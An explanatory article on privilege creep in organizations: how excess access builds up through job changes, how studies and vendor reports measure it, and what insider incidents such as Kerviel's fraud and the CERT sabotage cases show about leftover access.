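# Privilege creep and access reviews in organizations, and whether they offer a model for AI agents

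## How employees come to hold access they no longer need

Privilege creep is the gradual growth of an employee's computer access beyond what their current work requires. Organizations add access rights when someone takes on new work but seldom remove them when the old work ends, so a person who has held three jobs in one company may still be able to open the systems for all three. The employee can misuse the leftover rights, and so can anyone who steals the employee's login. Organizations respond by adjusting access when people join, move and leave, and by holding periodic reviews in which a manager confirms or revokes each right. They developed both practices for human staff, but AI agents, which are systems that use an AI model to choose and operate software tools, now also hold accounts and can accumulate permissions from one task to the next. Whether the practices would work for agents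 depends a good deal on how well they work for people.

### Accounts, rights and roles

An account is the identity a person uses on a computer system, usually a user name backed by a password or some other proof. An access right, or permission, lets an account perform one kind of action on one resource, such as reading a folder or changing a supplier's bank details. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses an airline as an example. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent has the same rights plus one more, which lets him print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline might want to withhold that right from the reservation agent so that a police request for the list goes to the right level of management.

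A large organization has far more access rights than anyone can keep in mind. Kern, Baumer and colleagues, in *Maintain High-Quality Access Control Policies*, counted 7,344 users, 662 applications and 290,916 different permissions in the central access data of a large financial company. The users held about 3.7 million permission assignments in total, or roughly 500 each.

Role-based access control is the usual way to make such numbers manageable. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), two researchers at the American standards institute NIST, proposed it for companies and civilian government offices. Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995) described the central idea in terms that still hold. Administrators attach permissions to roles, then make users members of those roles. A company defines a role such as "accounts payable clerk" once, and each new clerk added to it gets all its permissions. According to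 NIST, the model became an American industry standard in 2004.

Roles seldom cover all the access that employees hold. All five companies whose staff Kern and colleagues interviewed used roles, but all five also had rights that somebody had granted directly to a person. *Information Risk in Financial Institutions* (Sinclair, Smith and colleagues, 2007) describes field visits to retail and investment banks, including three weeks inside the security group of one investment bank. One retail bank had spent two years building 11,000 roles for its nearly 22,000 applications. At another firm, a team estimated that the existing applications would yield more simple roles than the firm had employees. Even a well-designed role doesn't reduce privilege creep by itself, because someone still has to remove an employee from the old role, and if nobody does, the employee keeps every right in it.

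### Least privilege

Security staff judge all this against least privilege, the principle that an account should hold only the rights its work requires. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in their 1975 tutorial that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces the tutorial's list of eight design principles to a 1974 article in which Saltzer named five. That article was about Multics, an early system that many users shared. A footnote in the tutorial marks the paragraph on least privilege as a revision of the 1974 text.

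The paper gives two main reasons for least privilege. Fewer privileges limit the damage from an accident or error, and they leave fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. The paper compares the principle to the military rule of "need to know". It also says that its principles work best as warnings and are not absolute rules, which later users of the term "least privilege" tend to forget.

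Least privilege depends on somebody knowing what a job requires. But Schneier (2009) argued in *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* that often nobody can tell what information an employee needs until the employee needs it, and that giving someone a whole file cabinet is much easier than picking out the right files. Excess access means the rights an account holds beyond those its present work requires. It is hard to measure partly because someone has to judge which rights the work requires, even though a computer can list those the account holds.

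A related rule, segregation of duties, says that no one person may hold rights that together allow an undetected fraud or error. Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, gives the example of an accountant who may both record and approve expenses. Either right would be unremarkable alone, but with both she could submit false claims, approve them herself and send the money to her own account.

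### Joining, moving and leaving

The joiner-mover-leaver process governs a person's access over the course of their employment. When someone joins, the organization creates an account and gives it a starting set of rights, usually from a role template. The Cloud Security Alliance's *"Set It and Forget It" Access Control is No Longer Enough* calls these rights "birthright access". The manager then requests whatever else the job turns out to need. When the person moves to another job, the organization should add the rights for the new job and remove those for the old one. Under the American federal control on personnel transfers, which Cloudaware's *PS-5 Personnel Transfer* reproduces, the organization should check at that point whether the person still needs their existing access. When the person leaves, the organization should remove all their access.

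Leaving is the easiest of these to automate, because all of the person's access should end. For *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (2009), Bauer, Cranor and colleagues interviewed thirteen administrators at two universities and three non-profit organizations. One university had linked its swipe-card system to the registrar's records, so that a card lost its rights automatically when its holder left. When a person changes role, someone has to decide which old rights the new job also requires, which the person will need for a few more weeks, and which should end at once. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risk from people and AI systems, notes that privilege creep can arise simply because organizations do not cancel former rights when employees change role.

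An access review is meant to catch unneeded access that the process misses. A reviewer goes through the existing rights and decides whether each should stay. According to Groll, the reviewer is usually the employee's supervisor but sometimes the application's administrator. Organizations run reviews in regular campaigns and keep the results for their auditors, who often require them.

### Why the excess builds up

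Employees keep access they no longer need mostly because it causes no problem that would prompt them to report it. They may not even know they have it. Missing access gets reported because it stops people from working. While Bauer and colleagues were interviewing a network administrator, he took a call about an employee who was filling in for someone in another department and could not log into that person's computer. During the call, he worked out the problem, decided whether to make a temporary exception and told his assistant how to fix it.

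Saltzer and Schroeder observed the same thing in software design. They wrote that when a mechanism fails by refusing access, the failure is detected quickly, but when it fails by allowing access, the failure may go unnoticed, because people doing their normal work don't test whether they can reach things they shouldn't. Their reasoning also applies to administrators' errors. Suppose an administrator's mistakes leave users with ten missing rights and ten excess rights every year. Users report the missing rights within days and the administrator supplies them, but the excess rights stay. After five years there are fifty excess rights and hardly any missing ones, even though the administrator made both kinds of mistake equally often.

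The people who could remove rights also have reasons not to. An administrator who removes a right that someone still needs will probably get a complaint the same day, while any harm from leaving a right in place is uncertain, probably far off, and likely to look like someone else's fault. Kern and colleagues found that uninterrupted business was the top priority at every company they interviewed, and that access teams often preferred to tolerate excess rights when in doubt. One interviewee explained that people who change departments often keep doing some of their old work for a while, so the team removes rights it knows to be outdated only after a transition period. The delay is sensible at the time of the move, but it makes removal a separate, later task that nobody is waiting for. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) attributes privilege creep to permissions being easier to grant than to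 revoke, and these interviews suggest where much of the difficulty of revoking comes from.

Employees can also keep access they no longer need because no one person has all the relevant information. Bauer and colleagues distinguish the people who decide what access should be from the people who set it in the system. A manager knows that a project has ended but usually cannot see the rights that went with it, and the administrator who can see those rights does not know that the project has ended. Six of the thirteen administrators said that in some cases nobody had told them about a departure or internal move that should have changed someone's access. Most of these interviews concerned doors and keys, and none took place in a for-profit company, so the proportion is weak evidence about business software. The banks had a similar problem, however.

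Sinclair and colleagues describe firms where one employee reports to several managers for different projects, so it is unclear who should approve or end the employee's access. At the investment bank, one group of 3,000 people went through 1,000 organizational changes during a few months of an access review. The reviewers could finish only by working from a snapshot of the access data, which they refreshed a few times. Records of who owns the data also go out of date. One university administrator in the study by Bauer and colleagues decided requests for files by asking the owner named in the system, and fairly often found that the owner had left.

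Employees often receive access for temporary work with no end date set. Forrester's *Dealing With The Access Hoarders In Your Organization*, a short piece by an analyst firm, lists special projects, role changes and department moves as sources of access that employees usually never give up. It offers no data for this, but the interviews show how it could happen. The administrator who took the phone call also complained that exceptions are hard to manage and easy to forget. Unless the system holds an expiry date, a right granted for two weeks of holiday cover becomes standing access, which stays usable until someone removes it. Another administrator entered students and other temporary staff with start and end dates, so their access ended without anyone having to remember it.

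Unneeded access can also pass from one person to another. A manager choosing among thousands of systems may not know which rights a newcomer will need. At the large investment banks, according to Sinclair and colleagues, managers commonly asked for a copy of the rights held by whoever had the most access in the department. That person had probably worked there for a long time in varied roles, and staff joked that one could trace a person's career from their access rights. The newcomer therefore started with access left over from someone else's old jobs.

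Finally, an employee can keep a permission after someone tries to remove it. An account may hold the same permission by two routes, for example through a role and through a direct grant made before the role existed. Taking the person out of the role then leaves the permission in place. Kern and colleagues found that 1,134,596 of the 3,666,181 assignments in the financial company's data, or 30.95%, were redundant. This figure shows how often a single removal could fail to take away a permission, but it counts duplicates and doesn't measure whether the employees needed the access.

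### One clerk, two moves

An invented example shows how these causes combine. A clerk joins a company to enter new suppliers into its purchasing system. She later moves to payment approval and then to financial reporting. Each job needs four access rights. At each move, the company adds the rights she lacks and removes none.

| Access right | Supplier entry | Payment approval | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
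| View supplier records | needed | needed | needed |
| Create a supplier | needed | excess | excess |
| Change a supplier's bank details | needed | excess | excess |
| Upload supplier contracts | needed | excess | excess |
| View invoices | not held | needed | needed |
| Approve payments | not held | needed | excess |
| Release a payment batch | not held | needed | excess |
| Run spending reports | not held | not held | needed |
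| Correct ledger entries | not held | not held | needed |
| **Rights held** | **4** | **7** | **9** |
| **Rights needed** | **4** | **4** | **4** |
| **Excess rights** | **0** | **3** | **5** |

The first move already breaks segregation of duties, because the clerk can now create a supplier and approve a payment to it. Both managers knew about this overlap and agreed to it for six weeks, because her old team had no replacement yet and needed her to keep entering suppliers. But nobody entered an end date for her access, and she kept it for a year and a half.

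The clerk's second move creates an unintended conflict between her access rights. The reporting manager requests the right to correct ledger entries, which analysts ordinarily use to fix payments booked to the wrong account. She still has the right to approve payments, which the payments manager requested when that was her job. Neither manager ever saw the two rights together, but the clerk can now approve a payment and then alter the record of it. With the supplier rights from her first job, she could invent a supplier, pay it and disguise the entry without anyone's help. Sinclair and colleagues describe a similar case from their work on banks, in which an accounts payable clerk keeps the right to write cheques after a promotion so that he can help at busy times, and his new job lets him edit or delete the records of those cheques. They call this a "toxic combination".

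Software could have blocked the second grant. The companies that Kern and colleagues interviewed all had segregation-of-duties rules, the simplest of which forbid one person from holding a particular pair of permissions. Such a rule would have worked here only if someone had thought of this pair beforehand, and if the system that checks the rule could read permissions in both the payment application and the ledger.

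The payments manager may eventually notice and have the clerk removed from the payment approver role. But if the clerk also has a direct grant to approve payments, left over from a week of holiday cover before her first move, she can still approve them even though her record no longer shows the role. And if a new analyst joins the reporting team before the role is removed and the team's manager asks for "the same access as her", the analyst starts with nine rights, five of them excess, and the same conflict.

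## How much access is excessive, and how it is measured

The clerk in the example ended up with nine rights, five of which (56%) were excess. This share was easy to work out because the table listed the rights each job needed.

In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) calculate the excess share of a person's access as FP / (TP + FP). True positives (TP) are the granted rights the person should have under the organization's security policy, and false positives (FP) are the granted rights they should not have. For the clerk, the excess share is 5 / (4 + 5). The formula needs a complete and correct policy, which they point out nobody has in a real access review. For their user study, they had to invent a marketing department and write down what each team did.

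People who estimate excess access in a real organization therefore use indirect measures. They ask experts, count the rights that nobody used over some period, or, more rarely, compare the rights with an independent statement of what the work requires. Published estimates range from about 20% to more than 99%, largely because they measure different things.

### Asking experts

Baumer and colleagues asked ten specialists in identity and access management what share of granted access is excessive in mid-sized and large organizations. The average answer was 22.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. All ten specialists were in Germany and had at least five years' experience. Six were consultants, one was an engineer, and three managed access inside a company. The researchers found them through personal and professional contacts. Two of the four researchers worked for Nexis, which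 makes the access review software used in the study.

The standard deviation describes how much the experts' answers differed. If the experts were a random sample of their profession, the average answer of the whole profession would probably be between about 18% and 27% (22.8% ± 2.26 × 6.4 / √10). This range doesn't account for the chance that experts are all wrong in the same direction, for example because consultants mostly see organizations that need help. The interview script also has just one line about excessive access, "Estimate the ratio of excessive granted access", so each expert had to decide what counts as excessive.

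The estimate is an informed guess, but it at least concerns the right quantity, which is unneeded access. An experienced person can allow for a task that comes up once a year, which can't be done from a computer log. Of the figures described here, this estimate is the best one for employees.

Vendor survey results, such as the software vendor CloudEagle's "one in two employees" figure, are also opinion, usually with less known about the respondents. A figure like CloudEagle's also counts employees rather than rights. If every employee held 500 rights and exactly one of them was excess, 100% of employees would have excess access, but only 0.2% of the rights would be excessive.

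### Counting rights that nobody used

Many systems record which permissions an account uses, so software can count exactly how many of the account's permissions are unused. Vendors often present this number as a count of unneeded permissions.

Suppose the clerk's company checks 90 days of her activity in the reporting job. She viewed supplier records and invoices, ran spending reports, and created two suppliers as a favor to her old team. She corrected no ledger entries, because the mistakes mostly come to light at the end of the year. She used four of her nine rights, and the number she left unused, five, is also the correct number of excess rights. But removing the five unused rights would take away the ledger right, which she needs, and leave her the right to create suppliers, which she should have lost two jobs ago.

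Rights needed for rare tasks can look unused if the log is too short. A right used on one day a year looks unused for about eleven months of the year if the company checks the last 30 days, and for about nine months if it checks the last 90. A right to restore systems after a disaster may go unused for years. A longer log doesn't help with the opposite error, because a right used every day looks needed even if the employee is using it for something improper.

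Some measures make the problem with rare tasks worse. *Reducing AWS Permission Explosion* (Moolrajani, 2023) proposes a "permission utilization ratio" for each permission in a role on Amazon's cloud. The ratio multiplies the share of days on which the typical user used the permission by the share of the role's members who used it at all. If one of 20 administrators restores a backup on one day in a year, the ratio is 1/365 × 1/20, or about 0.014%. That may be a good reason to ask whether all 20 need the permission, but it would be a bad reason to remove it from everyone.

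For its *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), Oso, which sells permissions software, worked with another company, Cyera, to analyze 3.6 billion application permissions held by 2.4 million workers. The workers used 4% of these permissions over 90 days. Oso counted a permission as used if the worker exercised it even once, so someone who could read a thousand documents and read only one counted as having fully used that permission. Oso also measured access to individual records and found that workers accessed 9% of the sensitive data they could reach.

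Much of the unused 96% seems to belong to people who never used the application. Oso reports that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers took any action during the 90 days, and that those who did used 17% of their permissions. A company can often close an unused account without much thought, but for an active user someone has to decide which of the other 83% the job might still require.

Oso acknowledges that its data come from companies that already invest in tools to manage access and data risk, so they may not be typical. It also had an interest in the result. In *We Finally Measured How Broken Permissions Are*, Oso's chief executive recalls promising to shave his head if workers turned out not to have far more access than they used. His claim that nobody had bothered to measure this in fifty years of talk about least privilege is not quite right, since another vendor had published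 a similar measurement for cloud systems in 2021.

### Where the 5% figure comes from

The earlier measurement is the source of a much-repeated claim that more than 90% of identities use less than 5% of the permissions granted to them. An identity here can be a person's account or one used by software. The claim goes back to the *State of Cloud Entitlements Report*, which the vendor CloudKnox released in April 2021 with separate figures for four platforms:

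| Platform | Share of identities | Share of permissions they used |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | more than 95% | less than 2% |
| Microsoft Azure | more than 90% | less than 2% |
| Google Cloud | more than 90% | less than 5% |
| VMware vSphere | more than 95% | less than 5% |

The commonly quoted figure is the one for Google Cloud. It also holds for the other three platforms, which is presumably why people cite it for all four. A month earlier, Security Boulevard's *Cloud Entitlements Are the New Security Perimeter* (2021) had reported looser numbers from more than 125 risk assessments, in which over 95% of identities used less than 10% of their permissions.

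Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, repeated the claim and credited it to 150 risk assessments by CloudKnox. Microsoft's *2021 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* then repeated it, by which time Microsoft was offering CloudKnox's product as its own. Microsoft's *CloudKnox Permissions Management CIEM White Paper* drops the words "more than 90%" and says that identities in general use less than 5% of their permissions. It also describes the unused remainder as "unnecessarily" open to misuse, although the logs showed only that the permissions were unused.

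The sample is large but not representative. CloudKnox offered free risk assessments to organizations that might buy its product, and an organization that accepts such an offer may already suspect a problem. Microsoft's report doesn't give the period over which it counted use, so readers can't tell how many rare but necessary tasks the count missed.

Most of the identities were probably software rather than people. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023) counts ten software identities for every human one, double the ratio in 2021. That implies a ratio of about five to one in the original data, so roughly five out of six identities were scripts, virtual machines and other software. The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence about employees, and weaker still about those who have changed jobs.

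The percentages also depend on how many permissions the platforms define. Microsoft counted more than 40,000 across the main clouds, and in 2023 it found that over half of all identities were "super admins" with access to everything. On a platform with 10,000 permissions, an administrator who holds them all would have to use 500 to reach 5% usage. Such broad access may well be a mistake, but even a busy administrator with good reason to hold it would use only a small percentage of the permissions.

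The 2021 report also states that 95% of permissions are unused, which does not follow from its finding about identities. Suppose 19 accounts hold 100 permissions each and use two, while another account holds 2,000 and uses 1,200. Then 95% of the accounts use less than 5% of their permissions, but all 20 together use 32%.

The data indicate that cloud accounts in the assessed organizations commonly held far more permissions than they used. The gap is too wide for permissions needed only for rare tasks to plausibly explain all of it. But it doesn't show what share of permissions could safely be removed.

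### Comparing permissions with program code

Software's code sometimes provides independent evidence of the access it needs, because it shows which actions the software can take. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) used this evidence to examine 789 serverless applications from public code repositories. Serverless applications consist of small functions that a cloud provider, in this case Amazon, runs on demand. The developers had written policies that grant these functions permissions to use storage, databases and other services.

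A tool called PrivLess reads an application's code and finds every call to a cloud service. It looks up the permission each call requires, then compares those permissions with the ones the policy grants. This method also covers code that runs only once a year, which a log can miss. The tool makes some allowance for permissions that the code needs but doesn't visibly request, such as permission to write logs.

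The developers had granted 538,390 permissions, and PrivLess inferred that the applications required 1,896. The excess is 99.65% of the permissions granted, but most of it comes from wildcards, which are patterns that grant many permissions at once. For example, a developer can type "s3:*" to allow every action on Amazon's S3 storage service. The researchers counted each of those actions as a granted permission. They give the number of S3 actions as 106 in one place and 229 in another, so a single "s3:*" adds at least 106 permissions to the total.

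The 184 applications that used wildcards for permissions averaged about 2,878 permissions each and together held roughly 98% of all the permissions in the study. The other 605 averaged about 15. The median application had nine permissions and required one, which represents the typical case better than the 99.65% figure. By the researchers' count, 47.7% of the applications had more permissions than they needed.

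The count also depends on whether permissions are assessed for the whole application or for each function in it. One task-management application had five functions that shared a policy with six permissions. Each function needed only one permission, so PrivLess counted 30 permissions granted and five required. The function that lists tasks didn't need permission to delete them, although another function did. Nearly 89% of the applications relied only on shared policies.

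PrivLess can overstate the excess because it misses calls that go through some third-party libraries or bypass Amazon's software tools. To check for this, the researchers tested five applications with reduced permissions, though one failed to deploy. In a local imitation of Amazon's cloud, 29 of 31 functions behaved as before, and on the real cloud 21 of 31 did. The researchers attribute only one failure to the reduced permissions. The paper also gives inconsistent averages for permissions per application, with 418.75 in the introduction and 683.37 in the results, while the totals give about 682. These problems are much too small to close a gap between nine and one, but they make the exact figures less reliable.

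The study measures excess permissions in software that developers configured too broadly, not rights that employees accumulated. Most of the excess could have been there since somebody wrote the policy, though some may have been left over from earlier work. One application had 126 grants for an image-recognition service that its code never called. The grants were intended for a feature that the developers had either removed or never built, and they would resemble privilege creep only if the feature had been removed.

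### Why the figures are so far apart

| Source | Excess or unused | Whose access | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumer and colleagues | 22.8% excess | Members of mid-sized and large organizations | Estimates by ten experts |
| Oso | 96% unused | 2.4 million workers | No use in 90 days |
| Microsoft, 2021 | More than 95% unused, for over 90% of identities | People and software | No recorded use, period not given |
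| Microsoft, 2023 | 99% unused | People and software | No recorded use |
| Yeboah-Duako and Datta | 99.65% excess | 789 applications | No matching need inferred from the code |

The experts' 22.8% and Oso's 96% could both be true of the same company. Suppose an employee's role bundles 50 permissions, of which she uses two. An expert who thinks in terms of roles would see one assignment that she needs for her job, while someone checking a log would find 48 unused permissions.

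The number of permissions per person varies with how finely a system divides them. The financial company that Kern and colleagues described had about 500 assignments per user, while Oso's data average 1,500 permissions per worker. Veza, another vendor, found roughly 1,400 per employee. A high count doesn't by itself mean that much of the access is excessive.

A percentage also counts every right equally, however much harm it could do. According to FedScoop, auditors at US Customs and Border Protection found that all of its more than 76,000 network users could reach a highly privileged service account, a type of account normally used by software. Any of them could use it to change passwords and other people's access. If each user had hundreds of rights, this one would barely change the average percentage.

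### Following people through job changes

Measuring privilege creep would require following the same employees from one job to the next, which none of the studies above does. The nearest evidence is a series of audits by the US Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), which examined how agencies managed the access of employees who left or transferred.

Excess access is easy to identify among leavers because they no longer need any, and the audits measured how often it occurred. At Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), 159 of 190 leavers still had access after their last day, and 25 of those accounts still had it at least 45 days later, according to Nextgov's *Cracks in ICE’s access controls increase agency cyber risk, watchdog finds* (2023). DHS OIG's *FEMA Should Improve Controls to Restrict Unauthorized Access to Its Systems* (2023) reports that 75%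 of the leavers' accounts it examined at the federal emergency agency still had access after their holders left. For Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), HSToday reports 98 out of a statistical sample of 297, or 33%. Jamison's *DHS OIG Finds Deficiencies in CBP’s IT Access Control* (2026) reports that 20% of the employee accounts sampled in the customs audit were not disabled promptly. These figures can't be used to rank the agencies because the tests differed. The USCIS test, for example, allowed a day's grace.

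The auditors report failures in managing movers' access, but give no comparable numbers. DHS OIG's *ICE Should Improve Controls Restrict Unauthorized Access Its Systems and Information* concludes that ICE did not consistently manage or remove access when people changed positions. DHS OIG (2022) found that USCIS had no process to adequately verify access after transfers between its offices. It recommended that USCIS set up a process to identify all transferred employees and check their access immediately. An agency can't count how many movers kept their old access if it can't reliably identify who has moved.

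The audits confirm that the removal step fails in real organizations, but they don't show how much access a person gains with each move. Microsoft's reports don't show this either. The share of granted permissions that were used fell from under 5% in the 2021 report to 1% in the 2023 report, which Microsoft interprets as a growing gap between permissions granted and used. But the later report covers over 500 assessments, up from about 150 in the earlier one, and the number of software identities per person had doubled. The change could come entirely from measuring different organizations and accounts.

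Oso likewise writes that permissions accumulate and are never revoked, but 90 days of activity can't show when anyone received them. Its findings suggest that fixed profiles, which bundle many permissions together, could also explain part of the excess. Companies still managed more than 80% of access through these profiles in the Salesforce systems Oso examined, and a new employee given one could have a large excess on their first day.

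The idea that access builds up over a career therefore comes mostly from interviews and snapshots. A snapshot would show the same nine rights for the clerk and the analyst who got a copy of her access, although the clerk collected them over two job changes and the analyst got them all at once. To tell the two cases apart, a company would need to compare the date of each grant with the dates of job changes and have someone judge which rights each new job required.

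## What leftover access did in known insider incidents

An insider incident is evidence of the harm privilege creep can do only if the insider used a right left over from earlier work. Security writers often cite insider incidents as evidence of this harm, but access can come from four sources, and someone could defraud the clerk's company through any of them.

| Source of the access | Example at the clerk's company | What would have prevented it |
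|---|---|---|
| Kept from an earlier role | The clerk, now in reporting, invents a supplier using rights from her first job | Removing her old rights when she moved |
| Kept after leaving | The clerk resigns, and a week later she logs in from home | Closing her access when she left |
| Too broad from the start | The new analyst misuses a supplier right that came with the copy of her access | Granting only what the job needed |
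| Proper to the current job | A payments clerk approves a false invoice | No removal of access, because he needs the right |

Strictly, privilege creep means only access kept from an earlier role. Access kept after leaving the organization is closely related, since a former employee's active login may also carry rights accumulated over years. Many incidents that people cite as privilege creep have another source.

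### Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale

Kerviel was a trader at the French bank Société Générale whose hidden bets on share indexes cost it €4.9 billion in January 2008. He had come to the trading desk from the middle office, which records traders' deals and makes the first checks on them. Bauer and colleagues open their paper on access control with his case and say he used "access rights that were not removed" after his transfer. The CFO's *Trade secrets*, a trade press article, likewise says he could still reach the back office systems through his old log-ins.

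The bank at first gave a different explanation. According to InformationWeek's *Rogue Trader Stole Passwords To Dodge Risk Controls, French Bank Says*, it announced that Kerviel had "misappropriated IT access controls belonging to operators" and that five years of back office work had taught him how its controls worked. If so, he used stolen access and inside knowledge.

Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (February 2008) withdrew seven suspected incidents of unwarranted access because the bank's task force had misread the evidence. The bank's final report, *Mission Green* (May 2008), found no sign that Kerviel had used anyone else's login without that person's knowledge. This finding is fairly credible even though the bank was investigating itself, because a bank might well rather blame stolen passwords than its own systems.

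The final report also explains how Kerviel hid the bets. Société Générale's *Explanatory note about the exceptional fraud* (2008) states that the bank's equities business was not supposed to bet on whether the market would rise or fall. Kerviel did so anyway by buying or selling index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a share index. He then entered a fictitious trade in the opposite direction, so that the two appeared to cancel out and the bank's risk figures stayed low. He chose fictitious trades that nobody would confirm for some time, such as those with a distant start date, and cancelled them before anyone checked. The inquiry counted 947 such trades.

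Another 115 transactions hid his profits. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a fake purchase of 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and a fake sale of the same number at €53, which created a false loss of €22.7 million to offset real gains.

He also hid profits with provisions, which are adjustments to the calculated value of a trader's positions. This is the only one of his techniques that involved access a trader shouldn't have had. The bank intended the function for trading assistants, but its software didn't stop traders from using it. The inquiry found at least nine fraudulent provisions among the 1,071 false entries it counted, ranging from about €63 million to nearly €1.5 billion. Kerviel may have entered only a few of them himself, because the inquiry reports that his trading assistant entered seven provisions of more than €50 million each. The bank saw signs that the assistant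 had colluded with him, but it couldn't question the assistant and left the matter to the courts.

The bank's repair plan also suggests that Kerviel's access was not left over from an earlier role. PwC (2008), which reviewed the plan for the board, lists a measure to end the front office's "write access" to middle office applications, meaning the right to enter or change data in them. If traders generally had this right, Kerviel probably had it because he was a trader. PwC did not audit the bank's IT security, so this is an inference from the repair plan.

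Most of Kerviel's access was therefore appropriate for his job, but a small part of it was too broad for any trader. His time in the middle office had taught him how the bank's checks worked. He knew, for instance, that the bank checked provisions only at the end of the month, so he cancelled his before then. He may also have kept some old rights, but the methods in the inquiry's account didn't depend on them. He could still have entered the 1,062 fictitious trades if the bank had removed all his middle office rights on the day he transferred.

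Kerviel's first significant hidden position dates from July 2005, thirty months before he was caught, so quarterly access reviews would have covered him about ten times. But each time, a reviewer would have confirmed his right to enter trades, because he needed it. A review of the provisions function itself, rather than of Kerviel, might have led someone to ask why traders could use it.

A review also needs a competent reviewer, and for part of this period Kerviel had no direct manager. The head of his desk resigned in January 2007, and the bank didn't fill the post until April. In March, Kerviel himself approved the earnings of his main trading account. By the end of that month he had built a hidden position of about €5.5 billion. His new manager had no experience of running a trading desk and didn't regularly check the database of the day's trades. According to the inquiry, regular checks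 would have exposed the fraud.

The inquiry mainly criticized the support departments for having no checks on cancelled trades, trades with distant start dates or very large positions. Such checks cover how someone uses a right, whereas an access review is for deciding whether he should have it. A different financial control eventually exposed Kerviel. Eight fictitious contracts with an outside firm made the bank's capital requirement look far too high, and the staff who calculated it kept asking why. By then he had bet €49 billion on a rise in the market. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing the position, a loss partly offset by the €1.5 billion he had secretly made the year before.

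### Former staff who got back in

The best evidence on leavers comes from a joint project of the US Secret Service and the CERT program, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University. Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined 49 incidents between 1996 and 2002 in which current or former staff or contractors set out to sabotage an organization or harm a particular person. They worked from investigators' reports, court records and interviews. They describe a number of cases without naming the organizations, including these five:

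| Former insider | Way in | When | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed system administrator | Remote connection and an unchanged master password | After business hours, date not given | System unavailable for three days |
| Consultant whose contract had ended | Administrator account that still worked | Not given | Several more accounts compromised |
| Developer laid off before Christmas | A former coworker's login | Three weeks after the layoff, and again six weeks later | Website defaced, customers' passwords emailed out, 4,000 price records falsified |
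| Technician who had resigned | Accounts he had created under false names | Several weeks after he left | Billing system and two databases deleted |
| Dismissed administrator at a defense manufacturer | Destructive program planted before he left | After his dismissal, date not given | More than $10 million, and about 80 layoffs |

The consultant is the clearest example of someone keeping access after leaving. Closing his account when the contract ended would probably have kept him out. His replacement noticed someone probing the network and tightened security, but the consultant still got in and installed a tool for controlling the system remotely. Investigators took several weeks to trace him.

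The dismissed system administrator's employer disabled his account at once but overlooked his remote connection through the firewall. It also didn't change the password for the root account, which has full control of the system. An access review might not have caught the unchanged password, because it lists the rights attached to each account, not the people who know its password.

Even if the developer's employer had closed his own account, he would still have had a way in. Keeney and colleagues recommend reminding a leaver's coworkers to change any password they might have shared. The employer investigated his first attack but failed to identify him before he attacked again. A court sentenced him to five months in prison and ordered him to pay $48,600.

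The technician had a poor relationship with his employer and had told a relative and a former coworker that he meant to harm the company. The owner nevertheless let him keep his email access as a paying customer. He attacked through the accounts he had invented, so removing his email access alone might not have stopped him. An access review could have done better here than the usual departure checklist, because someone comparing the accounts with the staff list might have noticed accounts that belonged to nobody.

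At the defense manufacturer, the administrator put all the company's production software on one server and intimidated a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. He then planted a logic bomb, a program that waits for a set time or event before doing damage. The damage came after his dismissal, but he had set it up with access he held as an employee, not with leftover access. Nothing the company did on his last day would have helped unless someone had found the logic bomb. A rule requiring two people for such changes, or a backup beyond his reach, would have been more useful.

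Even for an ordinary open account, a periodic review is likely to come too late. Suppose a former employee attacks three weeks after leaving, and the departure date is unrelated to the review schedule. The chance that a quarterly review falls within those three weeks is 21/91, or about 23%. For an annual review, it is 21/365, or about 6%. These figures assume that the reviewer spots the account and that someone closes it the same day. Even a perfectly timed review would not have stopped the laid-off developer, because he used the login of a coworker who still needed it.

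A former employee's responsibility for an incident, as in the December 2021 Cash App case at the payments company Block, therefore doesn't establish that leftover access was used. The employer may have left the person's account open, or the person may have used someone else's. The same uncertainty applies to the dismissed contractors whom American prosecutors charged in December 2025 with deleting US government databases. If they used access that had outlasted their jobs, it needed to be cut off at the moment of dismissal, because a review the next quarter would have come after the data was deleted.

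### What the 59% and 43% figures mean

Bauer and colleagues quote two numbers from the study of 49 attacks, which are that 59% of the insiders were former employees and that 43% still had authorized access when they attacked. Side by side, these are easy to misread as saying that 43% of the former employees could still log in. The 43% actually refers to all the insiders, and most of them must have been people who still worked there, who made up 41% of the total. The study divides the cases this way:

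| Access at the time of the attack | Share of cases | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 43% | 21 |
| Disabled by the employer beforehand | 31% | 15 |
| No longer authorized, but never disabled | 26% | 13 |

The 26% are the insiders who had leftover access. Keeney and colleagues say that they were able to attack after leaving because their employers had not disabled that access. Slightly more insiders attacked after their employers had disabled their access. In two other cases, the employer had deliberately let a former employee keep limited access, and both former employees used it in their attacks.

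The 26% figure is probably too low if leftover access includes passwords that former employees still know. Across all the cases, 33% of insiders used another person's login, 20% used an unauthorized account they had created, 15% used a shared account for administering systems or databases, and 13% used a company account. Some used more than one kind. In 65% of the 26 incidents where the researchers could find out, the employer had not changed shared passwords when the person left.

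The study can't show how often insiders used rights from an earlier role in the same organization, because it groups together all current employees with permitted access, whether or not their present work required that access. If the clerk had committed her fraud in one of these organizations, the study would have counted her as an authorized user, and her leftover supplier rights would not have appeared in the statistics. This may partly explain why privilege creep is so hard to find in incident data.

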